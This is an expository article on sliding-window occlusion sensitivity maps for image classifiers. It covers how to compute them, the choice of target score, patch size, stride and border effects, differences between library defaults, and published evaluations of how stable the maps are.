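# Sliding-window occlusion sensitivity maps for image classifiers

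## What an occlusion map is and where it came from

An occlusion sensitivity map, or occlusion map, is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a classifier's answer depends on. To make one, a researcher covers a small part of the image with a square patch, runs the classifier again and records how much its score for one class changes. The researcher repeats this with the patch in many positions and plots the changes as a heatmap. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a network that labels photographs correctly recognises the object or relies on its surroundings.

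In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran a classifier on a photograph of a freight car, and it gave that class a probability of 0.832. When a gray patch of 29 by 29 pixels covered part of the car, the probability fell to 0.391. The drop of 0.441 fills the map's cell for that patch position. The drop is negative where covering a region raises the score.

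### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it has learned. The classifiers in most of this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so they return 1,000 numbers. These raw numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For class i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

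pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the classifier's answer. One complete run from pixels to output is a forward pass.

A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, because every logit enters the sum. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives "dog" a logit of 5, "ball" 2 and "cat" 1. The probability of "dog" is then 0.94. If covering one region lowers all three logits by 3, that probability stays at 0.94, even though the logit for "dog" has fallen from 5 to 2. If covering another region leaves the logit for "dog" at 5 but raises the one for "ball" to 5, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.50. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) works with logits because a high probability may mean only that the other logits are low.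 Anyone making an occlusion map has to choose either the logit or the probability as the target score, the output to track.

Most image classifiers are one of two kinds of network. The first kind, the convolutional network, slides many small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights that responds strongly where the pixels under it match its pattern, and its responses across the image form a feature map. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network applied 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It then set negative responses to zero, kept only the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood (max pooling), and evened out the contrast between maps. This left 96 maps of 55 by 55 values for the next layer. After five convolutional layers, 256 maps of 6 by 6 values remained. Two fully connected layers, in which every value feeds every unit, and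 a softmax turned those 9,216 values into class probabilities. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, while some in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as dogs or keyboards.

A vision transformer starts differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into fixed squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treated each square as a token, the way a language model treats a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and puts one extra "classification token" at the front of the sequence. In every layer a mechanism called self-attention lets each token draw on all the others. A final layer reads the class off the classification token. So information from opposite corners of the image can mix in the very first layer,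 whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values and needs several layers to bridge the same distance. (Papers on vision transformers usually call the fixed squares "patches". Here a patch is only ever the square that covers part of the image.)

### What the heatmap is for, and why covering is an experiment

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, distinguish the global question of what sort of image gives a class its highest score from the local question of which parts of a particular image counted for or against the model's answer. A heatmap of importance addresses the local question. It may not trace the object's outline, because the model may depend on something else, and people often make heatmaps to find that out. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a network a photograph of several sheep, and it identified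 a cow as well. They made a heatmap for "cow" by hiding random parts of the image, and it highlighted the one black sheep. They suggested that the training data might contain few black sheep.

Covering part of an image is an experiment in which researchers change one thing, leave the rest alone and measure the result. Agarwal and Nguyen liken it to an intervention in causal reasoning. The ideal intervention would remove the object and show what was behind it. That is rarely possible, so researchers overwrite the object's pixels instead, and the choice of replacement matters a good deal.

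The experiment needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a convolutional network, a vision transformer or a classifier behind a web service whose owner keeps the weights secret, provided the service returns a score. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) therefore class it as an input modification method, one that treats the network as a black box.

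Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) published the best-known early version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a month after Zeiler and Fergus's paper. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel's value changed very slightly. A program computes it by working backwards from the score through every layer, using the weights and the intermediate values, and a single backward pass covers all the pixels. Grad-CAM, a later and widely used method, also needs the feature maps, which it weights by their average gradients. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, therefore opens the chapter on these techniques with a cat-versus-automobile network whose feature maps are exposed.

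The two approaches also measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while an occlusion map describes the effect of losing a whole region. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, point out that gradient images are often noisy, and that the gradient can be close to zero at a pixel that matters because the score has levelled off around its current value. However, a plain gradient is fast and has no settings to choose. An occlusion map requires one forward pass for every position of the patch, and the user has to choose a patch size, a fill and a stride (the distance the patch moves at each step).

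### The experiment of Zeiler and Fergus

In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Few people could explain why such networks did so well, and Zeiler and Fergus complained that without an explanation progress came down to trial and error. One worry was that a network could score well on cows by recognising the grass around them. Zeiler and Fergus had trained a modified version of the 2012 winner on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and they asked whether it identified the location of the object or just used its surroundings.

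They moved a gray square over three test images and recorded three quantities at each position:

- the activity of one feature map in layer 5, summed over all its locations, where the map was the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered image;
- the probability of the correct class;
- the most probable label.

Only the last two come from the classifier's output. The first requires access to the network's interior, and Zeiler and Fergus used it to check a separate tool they had built, which runs a network's operations roughly in reverse to show which image pattern activated a given feature map. When the square covered that pattern, the feature map's activity fell strongly, which supported the tool's results. The second quantity, drawn as a heatmap, became the standard occlusion map. Zeiler and Fergus did not give the square's size or stride, so nobody can repeat the maps exactly.

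The first image showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The network still classified the image as "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. Both the feature map's activity and the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball" where the square covered the face but not the ball.

The correct label for the second image was "car wheel". The strongest layer-5 feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The labels on the third map also included "racer", "cab" and "police van".

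The third image contained several objects, including human faces and an Afghan hound, which was the correct label. The strongest feature map responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. The predicted class varied much more than in the other two images. The key to the label map lists ten classes, including other dog breeds but also "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

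In two of the three images, the network's most active feature was not the one that mattered most for its answer. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the classifier using many feature maps at once. A single strong internal response is therefore not a reliable guide to importance, a problem the output-based map does not have.

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their three examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". Three images are too few to support that claim. They did not say how they had chosen the images, and they reported no count over a larger set, although the ImageNet validation set holds 50,000 images. Even if they had chosen the three at random and all three had shown this behaviour, the share of images on which the network behaves this way could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% level of confidence. The network's confidence also varied between the images.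 The colour scales of the three probability maps end near 0.9, 0.7 and 0.25, so in one image even the highest probability on the map was low.

A fall in probability when the square covers the dog shows that the dog matters, but the background may matter too. A small square hides only a little of the background at a time, so if a network recognised cows partly by grass, covering one patch of grass might barely change its output. The results do show that the network did not rely on context alone for these three images.

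### The companion test on five dogs

The 2013 preprint contains a second occlusion experiment, which Zeiler and Fergus left out of the version they published in 2014. They tested whether the network represents the same part of the face in the same way in different dogs, although nobody had designed it to do so. They picked five frontal images of dogs at random and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, then the nose. For comparison, they also covered random parts.

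For each image, they subtracted the features of the covered version from those of the original at layers 5 and 7, and kept only the signs of the differences. For each pair of images, they then counted the places where the signs disagreed (the Hamming distance). A low count means that hiding the left eye, for example, changes the features in much the same direction whichever dog is in the picture.

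| Part covered | Mean sign change, layer 5 | Mean sign change, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the results for the eyes differ clearly from those for random parts. The difference is less certain for the nose, because its range overlaps with the random one. At layer 7 the differences almost disappear, which Zeiler and Fergus thought might be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The test used only five images, which make ten pairs, but unlike the better-known experiment, it has a control condition and reports a spread.

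### Three measures from later work

Later researchers averaged results over many images instead of inspecting single ones. For example, Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 images, and Agarwal and Nguyen used 2,000 from each of two datasets. Readers need three of their measures to understand the results on patch size, fill and stride.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images are, and researchers apply it to pairs of heatmaps to see how far a change of settings alters the result. It compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows and averages over the windows. For two windows x and y,

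SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical heatmaps score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

Localisation error compares a heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Agarwal and Nguyen kept the part of the heatmap above a chosen fraction of its maximum, put a box around it, and divided the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together. The localisation error is the share of images where this ratio is below 0.5. The test is fairly strict about position, since two boxes of equal size score only 0.33 if one is shifted sideways by half its width. It is lenient about large objects. A box around the entire image, drawn without a heatmap, fails on only about 39% of ImageNet images, because in the others the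 object's box fills at least half the frame.

Petsiuk and colleagues object that this measure scores a heatmap on its agreement with people rather than with the model. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, a heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points. They proposed the deletion score instead. A program blanks out pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, tracks the probability of the target class, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 to zero over the whole image, the score is 0.45. If it falls in a straight line to zero over the first tenth of the pixels, the score is 0.045. The measure needs no human labels, but it relies on blanking pixels, so it shares that weakness with the occlusion maps it is often used to judge.

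## Making a map, step by step

An occlusion map requires a classifier f that returns one target score, an image x of d by d pixels, a patch size p, a stride s and a fill z. The fill is an image the same size as x that supplies the pixels shown inside the patch. In MATLAB, the image must already have the network's input size, according to MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*, so the patch size is measured in pixels of the resized image. For example, a patch 29 pixels wide on an image resized to 224 pixels hides as much of the scene as a patch 116 pixels wide on the 896-pixel original.

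### The algorithm

1. Run the classifier on the original image and store the target score f(x).
2. Put the patch in the top-left corner. Build a mask m, a grid the size of the image with 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.
3. Make the covered image x̄ = x(1 − m) + zm, multiplying pixel by pixel.
4. Run the classifier on x̄ and record the drop, f(x) − f(x̄).
5. Move the patch s pixels to the right and repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and move down by s pixels.
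6. Arrange the drops in a grid, in the order of the patch positions, and turn the grid into a heatmap the size of the image.

Bansal and colleagues write step 3 in this form. Because m is either 0 or 1, each pixel comes entirely from the photograph or the fill. If a pixel has the value 0.8 and the fill is 0.5, the classifier receives 0.8 when the pixel is outside the patch and 0.5 when it is inside. The formula also works for a patch with soft edges, where m is between 0 and 1. If m is 0.25, the same pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.725.

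The network has to run in evaluation mode. Many networks contain dropout, which switches off random units during training. If dropout stays on, the score changes between runs on the same image, and the map is wrong without any error message. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, sets evaluation mode automatically. Users of Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, have to set it themselves.

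The user also has to know whether the patch is applied before or after the image is normalised. Most ImageNet classifiers take normalised pixels, from which a program has subtracted the average colour of the training images. A patch filled with zeros is black if applied before that subtraction and an average grey if applied after it. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* applies the patch after normalisation, so its zeros are grey. Its patch measures 3 by 45 by 45 and hides all three colour channels at once, whereas a patch of 1 by 45 by 45 would hide only one channel at a time.

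The number of patch positions along one side of the image is

n = ⌊(d − p)/s + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The patch can start at the left edge and then at every s-th pixel, as long as its far side stays inside the image. For d = 224, p = 29 and s = 3, a setting that Bansal and colleagues used, (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66. The grid has 66 by 66 cells and costs 4,356 forward passes, plus one for the original image.

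Published formulas differ slightly. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) gives ⌊(d − p + 1)/s⌋. The two formulas agree at stride 1, but in the case above this one gives 65 because it leaves out the last position that fits. As a result, no patch reaches the final three pixels of any row or column.

### Probability or logit

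The choice of target score can determine whether a map shows anything. With two classes, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the target class. Suppose covering a region lowers the log-odds by 2 in each of two images. In the first, P falls from 0.60 to 0.17, a drop of 0.43. In the second, P falls from 0.998 to 0.985, a drop of 0.013. The drop in probability is about 34 times larger in the first image, even though the log-odds fell by the same amount in both.

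A probability map can therefore look blank when the classifier is very confident. Bansal and colleagues got blank maps at patch sizes of 5, 17 and 29 for an 84-pixel-wide picture of a tennis ball, which a network classified with a probability of 0.998. They thought the patches were too small to change the score much. The probability scale may also have contributed, since their colour scale ran from −1 to 1 and a drop of 0.013 covers less than 1% of that range. A map of the log-odds would show whether the patches had an effect that was invisible on the probability map.

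If the classifier gives the uncovered image a probability P for the class, covering a patch can lower that probability by at most P or raise it by at most 1 − P. When P is 0.998, the largest possible rise is 0.002, so the map can barely show regions that count against the class.

Logits have no such ceiling, but a single logit ignores the other classes. The earlier example with "dog" at 5, "ball" at 2 and "cat" at 1 shows the difference. With more than two classes, the log-odds of class c are

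ln(P_c/(1 − P_c)) = z_c − ln Σ exp(z_j),

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all the other classes. The table compares the three possible target scores for "dog".

| Effect of covering the region | Drop in logit | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three logits fall by 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ball" rises from 2 to 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 2.7 |

A logit map would mark only the region in the top row, and the other two maps would mark only the region below it. The logit map is misleading about why the classifier chose "dog" over the alternatives. Log-odds take account of the competing classes and do not flatten out as the probability approaches 1, but they can exaggerate trivial changes. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, though hardly any user would care about it. Log-odds are suited to comparing regions in images that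 are easy to classify, while probability is better for checking whether an occlusion puts the answer at risk.

In many programs, the model's output determines whether the map shows logits or probabilities. Captum tracks whatever number the model returns. The PyTorch tutorial uses Captum with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that outputs logits, so the tutorial's maps are logit maps. Adding a softmax to the end of the network produces probability maps with otherwise identical code.

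### Which class to track, and what to record

Nakandala and colleagues track the score of the predicted class, while Zeiler and Fergus tracked the score of the correct class. The two maps are the same when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, a map of the predicted class shows which regions supported the mistake, and a map of the correct class shows, among other things, which regions lowered that class's score.

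Sometimes there is no correct class to track. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* uses a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. The network, GoogLeNet, has no class for this cross. Its top class was "miniature poodle", with a probability of only 0.23, followed by another poodle class and "Tibetan terrier". MathWorks made a map for each of the three, with a patch of 15 pixels and a stride of 10. Laika's back supported both poodle classes, while the mouth and ears supported "Tibetan terrier". MathWorks therefore expected a photograph that showed more of the face to be classified as a Tibetan terrier, and a second photograph was. A map of the top class alone would not have led to this test, though one photograph is weak evidence for the page's claim that such images "will consistently be misclassified".

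Mapping more classes requires no extra forward passes, because each pass returns a score for every class. MONAI keeps all the scores and returns one map per class. It also returns the most probable label at each position, the third quantity that Zeiler and Fergus recorded. A label map shows where covering a region changes the predicted label and what the new label is. It doesn't show drops in probability that leave the top label the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.51 for the correct class.

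For the chosen class, the map can show the drop in probability caused by the patch, the remaining probability, or the ratio of the remaining probability to the original. Nakandala and colleagues illustrate the method with a retinal scan that a network labelled as diabetic retinopathy with a probability of 0.963. With a patch over part of the retina, the probability fell to 0.154, so the drop is 0.809 and the ratio is 0.154/0.963 = 0.16. An important region has a high drop but a low remaining probability and a low ratio. If red stands for high values and blue for low ones, the region is red in a map of the drop and blue in a map of either of the other two. Zeiler and Fergus drew the remaining probability, so the dog's face is blue in their map, while MathWorks draws the drop, so the important parts of Laika are red.

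An advantage of mapping the drop is that zero means "no effect". In a map of remaining probabilities, "no effect" is the original score, and a reader who does not know that score cannot tell a drop from a rise. Missing values can also mislead readers. Nakandala and colleagues let users place the patch at a few positions by hand, and they fill the untested cells with zero. Their map holds remaining probabilities, so an untested cell looks the same as one where covering the region reduced the probability to zero.

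The ratio helps compare images with different starting probabilities, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives the same ratio as one from 0.20 to 0.10. It makes no sense for logits, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the ratio but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### From a grid of drops to a heatmap

The grid of 66 by 66 drops is smaller than the image, and each drop belongs to a patch of 841 pixels. There are two common ways to turn the grid into a full-size heatmap. Bansal and colleagues assign each drop to the centre of its patch and upsample, filling in the pixels between centres by interpolation. Captum gives each pixel the average drop of all the patches that covered it.

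A single row of 13 pixels shows how the results differ. With a patch of 5 pixels and a stride of 2, there are ⌊(13 − 5)/2 + 1⌋ = 5 positions: pixels 1–5, 3–7, 5–9, 7–11 and 9–13. If the classifier depends only on pixel 7, and covering it lowers the score by 0.6, the drops are 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for patches centred at pixels 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
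|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and interpolate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

For example, patches 1–5, 3–7 and 5–9 all cover pixel 5, so its average is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. Interpolation produces a flat top as wide as the patch, while averaging narrows the top to three pixels but spreads weaker values further out, so neither method isolates pixel 7.

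Averaging can also lower the peak. Suppose instead that the score falls by 0.6 only when the patch hides pixels 5 and 9 together, perhaps because either one is enough for the classifier. Only patch 5–9 hides both. Interpolation gives 0.6 at pixel 7 and 0.3 at pixels 6 and 8. Averaging gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for pixels 5 to 9. The highest value on the averaged map is half the actual drop, and the value at the patch's centre is lower than those on either side. The grid is therefore the better source for the size of a drop.

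Upsampling the map with an ordinary image resize shifts values towards the edges of the image. The resize stretches the 66 cells over all 224 pixels, so the first cell starts at the image's edge. Its patch is centred 14.5 pixels in, so its value moves outwards by about 13 pixels. The shift shrinks to zero at the centre of the image. Placing the cells at their true centres before interpolating avoids it.

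The type of interpolation matters less, but it can make small details misleading. MathWorks offers nearest-neighbour interpolation, which shows each cell as a block, and bicubic interpolation, which gives a smoother picture but fits curves that can overshoot the measured values. In a common version of bicubic interpolation, four neighbouring drops of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6 produce a value of about −0.04 halfway between the second and the third. The heatmap then shows a slight rise in the score that the classifier never produced. MathWorks also lets the user turn off upsampling, which leaves the small grid of measured values.

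### What happens at the borders

The patches do not always cover the whole image. With d = 224, p = 29 and s = 16, the formula gives 13 positions per side. The last patch ends at pixel 221, which leaves a strip 3 pixels wide along the right and bottom edges, 1,335 pixels in all. These pixels are never occluded, so the map provides no evidence about their effect on the classifier's output. Upsampling hides the gap by filling it with values from nearby patches.

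Libraries handle the remainder differently. MindSpore, Huawei's framework, rounds down and leaves the strip uncovered. Captum rounds up and crops the last patch at the image's edge. In this example, Captum uses 14 positions per side instead of 13, or 196 forward passes instead of 169, and its last patch is only 16 pixels wide. In the bottom-right corner, the patch hides 256 pixels instead of 841. A smaller patch usually causes a smaller drop, so cropping can make the right and bottom edges look less important than the left and top ones.

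Captum also rejects any stride larger than the patch, unless the patch spans the whole image. A larger stride would leave gaps between the patches.

MATLAB has a setting that controls whether patches are clipped at the image border. With clipping off, it uses only full-size patches and starts in the corner, as in the algorithm above. With clipping on, it centres the first patch on the corner, so about three-quarters of that patch falls outside the image. Clipping treats all four edges more alike, and it allows a patch to hide a border region without hiding much of what lies further in. However, drops near the border then come from smaller patches than drops in the middle.

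Padding the image to make room for the patch has the same effect as clipping the patch at the image's edge, provided the program removes the padding before the forward pass. If the padding stays, the classifier receives a larger or rescaled image, and its score may change for that reason alone. Another option is to move the last patch back until it lines up with the edge. Every patch then has full size, but the last step is shorter than the others.

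The simplest remedy is to choose a stride that divides d − p exactly. For a 224-pixel image and a 29-pixel patch, d − p is 195, which is divisible by 3, 5, 13 and 15. A stride of 15 covers every pixel with full-size patches and needs 196 forward passes, the same number Captum makes at stride 16.

Even then, the program averages fewer values for pixels near the border. With p = 29 and s = 3, between 81 and 100 patches cover a pixel in the middle of the image, but only one covers a corner pixel. A single unusual drop can therefore strongly colour a corner, while in the middle it would barely change the average.

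### Defaults in current software

A user who keeps a library's default settings makes most of these choices unknowingly, and the defaults vary widely between libraries. The table adds *Occlusion sensitivity*, from the documentation of Xplique, another explanation library.

| Default | Captum | MATLAB (MathWorks) | MONAI, current | Xplique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | None; the user must choose | 20% of the input size | 16 | 3 |
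| Stride | 1 | 10% of the input size | 12 (patches overlap by a quarter) | 3 |
| Fill | 0 | Mean of each colour channel | Fades to 0 at the patch's centre | 0 |
| Target score | Whatever the model returns | The output the user names, normally a softmax probability | Softmax probability; sigmoid for one-channel images | Whatever the model returns |
| Assembly | Average over covering patches | One value per position, with optional upsampling | Average that gives more weight to patch centres | No overlap, so one patch per pixel |
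| Important regions | High values | High values | Low values | High values |

On a 224×224-pixel image, MATLAB's default patch is 45 pixels wide and hides 2,025 pixels, while MONAI's hides at most 256 and Xplique's hides 9. Maps from different libraries are therefore comparable only if the user sets the same values in each. The examples in the documentation also differ from the defaults. Xplique's, for example, uses a patch 10 pixels wide, a stride of 2 and a fill of 0.5.

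Xplique's documentation defines the map as computed from the score before the softmax. But its default code uses the model's output as is, so the map matches this definition only if the user removes the softmax from the end of the network. Users who prefer log-odds can supply their own scoring function in both Xplique and Captum.

MONAI needs more care because it applies its own final step to the model's output. For images with several channels, this step is a softmax. If the network already ends in a softmax, the function is applied twice, and in a model with 1,000 classes a probability of 0.998 becomes about 0.003. For images with one channel, which include most X-rays and CT scans, MONAI applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, so a class's score doesn't depend on the logits of the other classes. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 0.99, 0.88 and 0.73, whereas a softmax would give 0.94, 0.05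 and 0.02. The user can turn this step off or replace it.

With MONAI's default settings, the map holds the probability that remains when each region is covered, so the lowest values mark the most important regions. These are the "more negative values" in MONAI's documentation, although no value can be negative with these settings.

MONAI's method has also changed considerably between versions:

| Version | Patch size | Stride | Fill | Map contains | Important regions |
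|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONAI 0.4.0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Drop | High values |
| MONAI 0.5.1 | 15 | 1 | Mean of the image | Model's output on the covered image | Low values |
| MONAI 1.0 and later | 16 | 12 | Fades to 0 at the patch's centre | Probability on the covered image | Low values |

The patch size for version 0.4.0 comes from the code. The description gives 5, but the code stops one pixel short on one side, which also puts the patch slightly off centre. Version 0.5.1 clipped patches at the border and accepted only strides that divided the image size. It also covered one colour channel at a time, so a 224 by 224 pixel colour image took 150,528 forward passes at the default stride. A MONAI release before 1.0 let users cover either one channel at a time or all channels together, and the current version always covers them together.

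The meaning of the values reversed between versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.1, so a script that marks the highest values in red would highlight important regions under the older version and unimportant ones under the newer. To find out which convention a program follows, a user can cover the whole object by hand, check whether the target score falls, and compare the result with the map's colours.

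## Choosing the patch size

No default patch size suits every image, because the part of the image that the classifier's answer depends on can be as small as an eye or as large as a fence. If the patch is much smaller than that part, it leaves most of the part visible, so the score doesn't drop and the map is blank. A much larger patch lowers the score from many positions, so the map marks too wide an area.

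### Patches smaller than the evidence

Bansal and colleagues produced both errors with two artificial images, each showing a tennis ball on an empty background of 224 by 224 pixels. The ball was 84 pixels wide in one image and 19 in the other. They moved patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels across both images at a stride of 3. For the larger ball, the three smallest patches gave the blank maps described earlier.

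These patches hide little of the ball. A disc 84 pixels wide has an area of about 5,540 pixels, and a 29-pixel patch hides 841 of them, or 15%. With the ball uncovered, the probability is 0.998, or 6.2 in log-odds. If hiding each 1% of the ball lowers the log-odds by 0.1, then the probability barely changes until the patch hides about a third of the ball. The 29-pixel patch lowers it only to 0.991, while the 53-pixel patch, which hides 51% of the ball, lowers it to 0.76.

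Even a small patch can produce a visible map. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, removed single pixels from a photograph of an elephant and were surprised that AlexNet's prediction changed. They measured the change in log-odds, which keeps small effects visible. The map clearly traced the elephant's outline, but they found it hard to interpret which pixels counted for the class and which against. They recommended larger patches for telling the two apart.

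A map can also be blank because a second piece of evidence elsewhere in the image is enough on its own for the classifier.

### Patches larger than the evidence

Simple counting gives the size of the opposite error. Take an object w pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide that moves from left to right one pixel at a time. The patch first touches the object when its right-hand column reaches the object's left-hand column. It last touches the object when its left-hand column lies on the object's right-hand column. That makes w + p − 1 positions in all. If the score falls at every one of them and the program writes each drop at the patch's centre, the object appears on the map with a width of

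w + p − 1.

Averaging over the covered pixels spreads the response further. The first patch to touch the object also covers p − 1 pixels to the left of it, and the last covers p − 1 pixels to the right. All these pixels receive part of a drop, so the width becomes

w + 2(p − 1).

For the 19-pixel ball and the 53-pixel patch, the two widths are 71 and 123 pixels. The marked squares have 14 and 42 times the area of the smallest square that contains the ball. The effect is mild with small patches. For example, *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages drops over a 5-pixel window at stride 1, which adds at most 8 pixels to an object's width.

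| Patch size | Share of the 84-pixel ball hidden | Drop in probability in the example above | Width of the 19-pixel ball, drops at centres | Width of the 19-pixel ball, drops averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.0001 | 23 | 27 |
| 17 | 5% | 0.001 | 35 | 51 |
| 29 | 15% | 0.007 | 47 | 75 |
| 41 | 30% | 0.04 | 59 | 99 |
| 53 | 51% | 0.24 | 71 | 123 |

The widths in the table are upper limits, because they assume covering a single column of the object is enough to lower the score. If the patch has to hide at least k of the object's w columns, the marked region is w + p + 1 − 2k wide when drops are plotted at the patch centres. With k = 10, just over half of the 19-pixel ball, a 53-pixel patch gives a width of 53. Whenever the patch has to hide about half the object, the marked region is about as wide as the patch, whatever the size of the object, so a reader could mistake the patch's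 outline for the object's.

In the maps that Bansal and colleagues made of the small ball, the red square grew with the patch. Stretching from an ordinary image resize probably added to the growth. At a patch size of 53 and a stride of 3, it makes a 71-pixel response look about 91 pixels wide, while at a patch size of 5 it adds less than 1%. In a photograph of a burning match, the red region over the flame also grew with each increase in patch size.

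The spread matters for any test that draws a box around the marked region. Suppose the object is square, each drop is plotted at the centre of the patch, and the box encloses the whole response. This box then overlaps the object's own box by the required half only if the patch is no wider than about 41% of the object's width plus one pixel. The limit is 35 pixels for an 84-pixel object and 8 pixels for a 19-pixel object. Drawing the box around only the highest values trims the edges of the response, which allows a wider patch.

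### The effect on 1,735 photographs

Bansal and colleagues then measured how much the patch size matters on real photographs. They used 1,735 images from the ImageNet validation set and four convolutional networks that all classified every image correctly. Two were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions of these, trained to resist small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier. The stride was 3 throughout.

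In the first comparison, they made a map of each image at a patch size of 29 and measured its similarity to the maps at 5, 17, 41 and 53. In the second, they compared a patch size of 53 with 52 and 54. They also calculated the standard deviation of each image's localisation error across the patch sizes and averaged these standard deviations over all the images. The figures after the ± signs are these averages, so they show how much a single image's localisation error varies, on average, when only the patch size changes.

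| Network | SSIM, 5 to 53 pixels | Localisation error, 5 to 53 pixels | SSIM, 52 to 54 pixels | Localisation error, 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.339 ± 0.219 | 0.92 | 0.352 ± 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.416 ± 0.283 | 0.96 | 0.465 ± 0.118 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.65 | 0.334 ± 0.173 | 0.99 | 0.347 ± 0.042 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.349 ± 0.207 | 0.99 | 0.367 ± 0.066 |

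Changing the patch size by one pixel left the heatmaps nearly identical, with SSIM between 0.92 and 0.99, but the localisation error still varied. Its standard deviation was 0.093 for the standard GoogLeNet (26% of the mean error) and 0.118 for the standard ResNet-50 (25%). Bansal and colleagues report this variation as about 10%, describing it in one place as a standard deviation and in another as a share of the mean. Only the first description fits their figures, so the 10% means about 10 percentage points.

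The variation is uneven across images, which the averages don't show. Each map either passes or fails the localisation test, so an image contributes to the variation only if its result changes between patch sizes. With three patch sizes per image, a standard deviation of 0.093 means that the result changed for roughly 16 to 20% of the images, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. For ResNet-50, the share is 20 to 25%. By the same calculation, the result changed in the wider comparison for about half the images with GoogLeNet and more than half with ResNet-50.

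The test's threshold probably explains why one pixel can matter so much. A faint region that rises just above the cut-off for the box can suddenly enlarge the box. The overlap can also fall from 0.51 to 0.49 without any visible change in the map.

The mean error over all images, by contrast, is almost the same in both comparisons (0.35 and 0.34 for GoogLeNet), because images that fail at one patch size offset others that fail at another. A paper that reports only the mean for its chosen patch size can therefore look reproducible even if many of its maps would fail the test at a different size.

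ResNet-50 seems to contradict the general pattern, because its maps were the most alike across patch sizes while its localisation error varied the most. Nearly blank maps may explain this. For maps that run from −1 to 1, the constant c₂ in the SSIM formula is usually 0.0036. Where the drops vary by much less than 0.06, this constant dominates the formula, and two faint maps count as similar even if they mark different places. The localisation test rescales each map to its own maximum, so these differences still affect the localisation error.

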